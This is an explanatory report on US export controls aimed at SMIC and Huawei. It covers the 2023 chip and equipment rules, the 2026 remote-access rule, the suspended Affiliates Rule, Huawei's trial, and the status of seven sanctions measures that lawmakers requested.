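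The 2023 rule also covered Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, through which those companies could previously have bought restricted chips. BIS now required a license for sales to any buyer, wherever located, if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It reviewed those applications with a presumption of denial. BIS also extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries, but with a presumption of approval for most buyers there.

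The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since loosened parts of these rules. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the Nvidia H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. The requirement for foreign subsidiaries remained in place, and BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026 to remind exporters of it (Tolomia, 2026).

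### What could affect SMIC's production

The AI chip rule had almost no effect on SMIC's factories, because it restricted the chips Chinese companies could buy from Nvidia and others, not the machines and parts SMIC needed. If anything, the rule helped SMIC's business, because customers who could not buy Nvidia chips had more reason to buy Huawei's, which SMIC makes.

The equipment rule mattered much more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) expanded the list of machines that need a license for export to anywhere in China. It also changed the rules for some DUV lithography machines made abroad.

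Under the "de minimis" rule, a foreign-made machine can ordinarily go to China outside the EAR if controlled US parts make up no more than 25% of its value. BIS cut that allowance to zero for one class of DUV machine bound for advanced factories, unless the exporting country had its own control on the machine. A single controlled US part could then bring a Dutch machine under US licensing.

The class covers machines with an overlay error above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nanometers. Overlay error is how far a machine misaligns a new pattern with one it printed earlier. Dutch controls already covered ASML's more accurate models, but not those in this range, such as the NXT:1980i. These machines were useful for making 7-nanometer chips without EUV, because that requires multiple patterning, which depends on accurate alignment.

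This part of the package could slow SMIC's expansion at its advanced plants. It could not take back machines that SMIC already owned, and other SMIC plants could still buy the same models for older chips, so there was still a risk that machines would be moved between plants. One commenter on the 2022 rules had warned the Bureau of Industry and Security that Chinese chipmakers might resell equipment or whole production lines to military manufacturers. The bureau replied that such transfers already needed authorization and that toolmakers usually had staff on site. Neither safeguard would help much if a company hid a transfer, though on-site staff might notice that a machine was missing.

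Industry sources later told CSIS of another gap, which let two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, and a Huawei plant in Dongguan legally buy the kinds of etching, deposition and inspection tools SMIC needed. The tools were restricted only for certain users and uses, and SiEn and Pensun told US suppliers they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nanometers, according to Wccftech. The sources linked these tools to SMIC's plans to expand.

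Trade figures suggest that the rules did not cause a sudden drop in exports. Direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China were $5.1 billion in 2022, $4.4 billion in 2023 and $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. These totals exclude equipment that US companies sold through other countries, which may be much of the trade. In December 2024 BIS added further controls on DUV equipment and multiple-patterning techniques, which suggests that the 2023 list had not been enough.

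Kendler gave the House a more favorable account that December. She pointed out that SMIC had removed 14-nanometer manufacturing from the services listed on its website, and that China's only maker of lithography machines was still at the 90-nanometer generation. The website change is weak evidence, since SMIC was by then making a chip more advanced than 14 nanometers. The state of China's lithography machines is good evidence that the country depended on foreign lithography.

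The 13 Entity List additions were two designers of AI chips, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries. BIS also applied a foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to them, so SMIC could lose customers. But unless BIS was willing to enforce the rule inside China, it would work no better than the Huawei FDPR, which had not kept the Kirin 9000S off the market. The additions did not change the license review policy for SMIC or Huawei.

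### Did the letter influence the rules?

The letter probably had little influence on the October 2023 rules. The equipment rule appeared on the website of the White House budget office on October 4, 20 days after the letter. Former officials told Reuters that such rules generally do not reach that stage until Commerce, Defense, State and Energy agree on the content, Asia Times reported. Drafting a long technical rule, getting four departments to agree on it and submitting it in under three weeks would have been very fast.

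The text of the rules also points to earlier work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had received 43 public comments on the October 2022 package, and it responded to them by topic in the two new rules. BIS wrote that it had worked with its technical advisers on the AI chip thresholds since publishing the original version. Before the phone came out, the United States had also been negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands to align their equipment controls with its own.

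Kendler described the package as "targeted, appropriate adjustments" rather than new rules or policy objectives. She had an interest in saying so, because it implied that the 2022 approach was sound and that BIS had not given in to its critics. But the contents support her description, since a package written in answer to the letter would surely have included measures specific to SMIC or Huawei, and this one did not.

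The phone and the letter could have affected the timing or a late decision on some detail. But Commerce published the rules ten days after the first anniversary of the original ones, which explains the date just as simply.

### The cloud computing request

McCaul and Gallagher's third request took three years. The October 2023 rules controlled chip sales but did not require a license for cloud computing, so a Chinese company could still rent time on restricted chips in a data center elsewhere. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system meant partly to limit this kind of access. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and never enforced it. The House meanwhile passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access (Tang 2026, *Trump administration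 moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally acted in November 2026, when it issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. A data center also needs a license if it starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what online shoppers see.

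"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 2,400 A800s, at one data center or across several linked to work as a unit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company can rent less than this without triggering the requirement, so the threshold limits training of the largest models but leaves room for much other work.

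The rule falls somewhat short of what the two chairmen wanted. They asked for a license requirement on the cloud service itself, but BIS requires one for the chips behind it, and only above the threshold. BIS will also judge applications case by case instead of presuming denial. But the rule goes further than their request by requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. In those countries, companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.

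John Moolenaar, who now chairs the Select Committee on the CCP that Gallagher once led, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a sign that the US was "serious about closing dangerous export control loopholes".

The 2023 letter had little visible influence on this rule. The more immediate pressure came from a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rented computing power to Chinese firms from data centers in Southeast Asia and was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. McCaul and Gallagher had complained that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lacked the will to act, and BIS did not write this rule. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

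The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Data centers already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

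## The seven measures: how each would work and what became of it

Estevez could have carried out only part of the list himself. BIS could revoke licenses and, working with other departments, tighten Entity List entries and license review policies. But only the president could start a sanctions program or an import ban, and only the Justice Department could bring criminal charges. As of December 2026, the government does not appear to have adopted any of the seven measures in full.

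| Measure | Who decides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Full blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei | President and Treasury | No such sanctions |
| 2. Import ban on SMIC chips | President | No ban |
| 3. Entity listing of all subsidiaries, with an FDPR | BIS with other departments | Partial; rule on majority-owned affiliates under suspension |
| 4. Denial of all items to Huawei and its successors | BIS with other departments | No blanket denial; Honor still off the list |
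| 5. Denial of all items to SMIC | BIS with other departments | Tighter limits, mainly on advanced production |
| 6. Revocation of all licenses | BIS | Some revocations in 2024 |
| 7. Criminal charges against executives | Justice Department | No known charges over the phone chip |

### Full blocking sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president restrict dealings with foreign parties after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The president usually issues an executive order describing the conduct to be punished. The Treasury, in consultation with the State Department, then names the people and companies that fit the description. The members wanted the government to create a new program for Chinese companies that "flout U.S. technology controls" and use it against SMIC and Huawei (House Foreign Affairs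 Committee).

Export controls limit what a company can receive. Blocking sanctions would also stop Americans from buying from it, paying it or handling its money, and would freeze its property under US jurisdiction. The sanctions would extend to subsidiaries, because the Treasury treats any company at least half owned by blocked parties as blocked. Many foreign banks would probably drop Huawei and SMIC to protect their own access to dollars.

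American companies would also lose income. Huawei's lawyer told a Brooklyn jury in 2026 that the company had paid billions of dollars in licensing fees over the years, with 75% going to US companies (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). Under full blocking sanctions, such payments would need the Treasury's permission.

The Treasury already had both companies on a weaker list, which has barred Americans from buying their publicly traded securities since 2021. The ban matters more to SMIC, whose shares trade publicly, than to Huawei, which is privately held.

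### An import ban on SMIC's chips

Under 19 U.S.C. § 1864, the president may restrict imports from anyone who "violates any national security export control". The statute does not mention a conviction, but the president would need some basis for saying that SMIC had broken the law. No agency has published a finding that it did. BIS came closest in May 2025, when it assessed that Huawei had violated US export controls in developing its Ascend AI chips, according to the Congressional Research Service.

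The statute also has a drafting problem, because it covers controls imposed under section 4604 of title 50. Congress repealed that section in 2018, according to a note in govinfo's *Import sanctions for export violations*. BIS now relies on the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed the same year. A president could argue that the new act took over the old one's role, but an importer could challenge that in court.

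Unlike export controls, which restrict what SMIC can buy, a ban would reduce what it earns. The effect would depend on whether the ban covered finished products. Chips often enter the country inside phones, appliances and other goods, which a ban on loose chips would miss. A broader ban would force manufacturers to trace parts worth a few cents.

The government has taken milder steps. A defense law passed in 2022 will bar federal agencies from buying many electronic products containing SMIC chips, starting in December 2027. In January 2025 the United States doubled its tariff on Chinese semiconductors to 50%.

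### Listing every subsidiary, with an FDPR

BIS had already done much of what the members requested here. Both parent companies and many of their affiliates were on the Entity List, and Huawei had its own FDPR. The members' new requests were an FDPR for SMIC and coverage of every subsidiary BIS had not named.

In December 2024 BIS extended the FDPR to more chipmaking equipment and placed further restrictions on 16 Chinese organizations, the Congressional Research Service reports. The 16 appear to include several SMIC plants. The rule requires a license for certain foreign-made tools, which narrows the gap that had let US companies supply SMIC from factories in Singapore and Malaysia. But unlike the Huawei rule, it exempts equipment shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and other partner countries, which makes it much weaker.

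The subsidiary problem was broader than these two companies. BIS usually listed companies one by one, so an unlisted subsidiary could keep buying. After BIS listed part of SenseTime, a Chinese maker of AI surveillance equipment, the company told investors that the listing had no "material adverse impact". The House Foreign Affairs Committee cited this case in its December 2023 review and recommended that BIS at least adopt the Treasury's 50% ownership test.

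BIS did so in September 2025. Its Affiliates Rule automatically applied Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). For example, if Huawei owned 30% of a company and SMIC owned 25%, the rule would cover it because their combined stake is 55%.

The rule was in effect for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). A year later, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, without giving a reason. China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 US organizations by two months, saying this carried out the results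 of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

### Denying everything to Huawei and Honor

BIS already presumed denial for most items going to Huawei. A policy of denial would end case-by-case review for some foreign-made items below the 5G level and give officials less discretion to approve the rest. BIS does not appear to have made that change.

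The members also wanted the policy to cover Huawei's "successors", and named Honor. Honor was Huawei's lower-priced phone brand until November 2020, when Huawei sold it to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. Huawei reportedly transferred some of its research teams and chip design capabilities with the brand. The Congressional Research Service explains that Honor could resume business with US suppliers because BIS did not list the new company.

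Whether Honor belongs on the list depends on how independent it is of Huawei. If Honor still served its former owner's interests, its sale would have been an easy way around the controls, but US sales to Honor would not necessarily help Huawei if the two were competitors. The public evidence about the transferred staff and technology raises suspicion but does not show that Honor passes restricted goods to Huawei.

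BIS would not need proof of that to act, because the standard for listing is low. The committee's staff knew of no Chinese company that had overturned an Entity List designation in court. McCaul and several senators had already asked the Commerce Department to list Honor. BIS therefore seems to have left Honor off the list by choice rather than for lack of legal power.

The Affiliates Rule would probably not cover Honor even if it took effect, because the rule depends on ownership and Huawei said when it sold Honor that it would keep no shares. To restrict Honor, BIS would have to list it by name, which it does not appear to have done by December 2026.

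### Denying everything to SMIC

The members wanted BIS to deny SMIC all items, "not just those below 14nm". This would mainly affect plants that make older generations of chips, such as those for cars and household appliances. The members also wanted BIS to remove all license exceptions, but SMIC's listing had already removed most of them.

The case for including older plants is that much of their equipment can also make advanced chips. BIS accepted part of this argument in December 2024, when it added controls on tools that work for both older and advanced chips, but it did not cut off the older plants completely. In August 2025, the Congressional Research Service still listed equipment and technology for older chips among the parts of the supply chain open to China.

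BIS has continued to focus on advanced chips since then. Besides restricting remote computing, its November 2026 rule tightened the checks that chip factories must make before treating an advanced chip as exempt from AI chip controls, according to Morrison Foerster. The stricter checks make it harder for Chinese designers to have AI chips made abroad, but do little to stop US suppliers from serving SMIC's older plants.

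### Revoking existing licenses

Revoking licenses was the measure BIS could have carried out fastest, because it can do so without advance notice. It moved first against SMIC South, SMIC's most advanced factory. Reuters reported in February 2024 that the Commerce Department had sent dozens of letters to US suppliers in late 2023, suspending permission to sell to the factory.

That April, Huawei drew attention to the licenses by releasing a laptop with Intel's Core Ultra 9 processor. Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Elise Stefanik urged Raimondo to revoke every Huawei license immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Call for Revoking Huawei’s Export Licenses*. In May the department revoked some of them, including ones that Intel and Qualcomm had used to sell laptop and phone chips to Huawei. By early July it had revoked eight.

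The damage to the two suppliers seems to have been limited. Intel told investors that its quarterly revenue would be within its forecast range but below the midpoint. Qualcomm had already said that it expected no chip sales to Huawei after 2024, because Huawei was now using its own 5G processors. The Kirin chip that had prompted the letter was replacing Qualcomm chips that the members wanted to block.

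Other licenses remained, and in July 2024 the House Appropriations Committee called on BIS to rescind all licenses for sales to Huawei, SMIC and their subsidiaries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Panel Wants to Revoke Export Licenses for Huawei, SMIC*. The committee was concerned that BIS still allowed sales of consumer chips to Huawei, and that "monopoly licenses" gave some US suppliers an advantage over competitors without them. It wanted BIS to consider a market review before issuing any license. The committee's bill would have given BIS $186.7 million, $4.3 million less than the year before, while assigning it more work.

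The bill did not become law. Congress instead funded the department through a continuing resolution in March 2025, and BIS does not appear to have revoked all the remaining licenses since then.

### Criminal charges against executives

BIS agents can investigate export violations, but Justice Department prosecutors decide whether to bring criminal charges. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who willfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. "Willfully" generally means that the person knew the conduct was illegal, though not necessarily which rule it broke. Prosecutors must prove willfulness beyond a reasonable doubt, while BIS can usually impose a civil penalty without proving it.

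That standard would make a case over the phone chip difficult. SMIC almost certainly knew that it was making a processor for Huawei, but prosecutors would also have to show that a particular executive knew the delivery was illegal. An executive could claim to have believed that US law did not cover a sale between two Chinese companies. Internal messages or warnings from lawyers could disprove that claim, but no such evidence is public.

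Prosecutors would then need to get the executive into a US courtroom. China does not extradite its own citizens, so prosecutors would probably have to wait for the executive to travel abroad. They tried this with Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, whom Canadian police arrested in 2018 on a US warrant. She returned to China in 2021 after reaching a deferred prosecution agreement, and the Justice Department later dropped the charges (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*).

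The case against Huawei itself went to trial in Brooklyn in September 2026. Prosecutors first announced charges in early 2019 and later added racketeering and trade-secret conspiracies in a 16-count indictment, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York's *Chinese Telecommunications Conglomerate Huawei and Subsidiaries Charged in Racketeering Conspiracy*. The charges predate both the letter and the Mate 60 Pro, and concern stealing competitors' technology and concealing business in countries under US sanctions, such as Iran and North Korea.

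On November 24 the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of the 12 counts before it, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets and bank fraud. It acquitted the company of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Huawei plans to appeal, and could face billions of dollars in penalties at its sentencing in September 2027, Sisak and Neumeister report. No executive stood trial, so even this verdict did not give the members what they had requested.

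### A total cutoff or targeted controls?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's case for a cutoff starts from the view that no buyer in China can guarantee civilian use. In its 2023 review, the committee argued that Chinese law and policy push companies to share useful technology with the military, so licensing officials should presume that every Chinese organization would divert what it bought to military use.

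The review cited US chip technology in China's hypersonic weapons program, and Intel and Nvidia chips in its top nuclear weapons laboratory. Both cases are good evidence that US controls had failed to keep technology from the Chinese military. But neither shows that the technology came from a licensed sale to Huawei or SMIC, so cutting off the two companies might not have stopped the military from getting it.

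The committee also argued that refusing more licenses would cost little. Licensed exports of controlled items to China were worth $1.5 billion in 2021, about 1% of all US exports there. But that figure leaves out ordinary goods that need a license only because the buyer is on the Entity List, which a ban on all items would also cover. One company, Applied Materials, told investors in October 2025 that the Affiliates Rule would reduce its revenue by about $600 million in its next fiscal year.

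BIS preferred what Kendler called a "scalpel approach", which restricts the most sensitive technology and leaves most other trade alone. Its main argument was that controls work poorly when buyers can get the same item elsewhere, which Kendler, borrowing from a former official, compared to "damming half the river". If BIS stopped US companies from selling tools to SMIC's older plants, for instance, Japanese or Dutch companies might take the orders. The committee also wanted allies to join in, but was more willing than BIS to act before they agreed.

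Industry adds that lost sales leave US companies with less money for research and give Chinese customers a reason to support local suppliers. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, before declining. But CRS also points out that China already aims for self-reliance and restricts foreign companies as its own become capable. Continued sales might therefore only delay the loss of the Chinese market.

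A cutoff could also lead China to retaliate, as events in 2025 showed. In May the US government told makers of chip design software that they needed licenses for sales to China. It dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to US companies. In November it suspended the Affiliates Rule. If the United States could not sustain these narrower measures, it would probably struggle to sustain a complete ban on trade with Huawei and SMIC, two of China's most important technology companies.

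Both sides can explain Huawei's growth into an alternative to Nvidia. Supporters of a cutoff can blame gaps in the controls, and opponents can blame the controls for pushing Chinese customers toward Huawei. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory that now limits Huawei's AI chip production is more informative. BIS restricted this memory in December 2024 and used the FDPR to cover South Korean producers. Only a few companies make it at scale, so the shortage is consistent with BIS's view that controls work best where foreign substitutes are scarce.

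The committee's argument is stronger for chipmaking tools and spare parts, because BIS has few ways to check which chips SMIC makes with them. A ban on these items for every SMIC plant would address that risk if Japan and the Netherlands joined it, and BIS would not also have to block unrelated goods such as office furniture.
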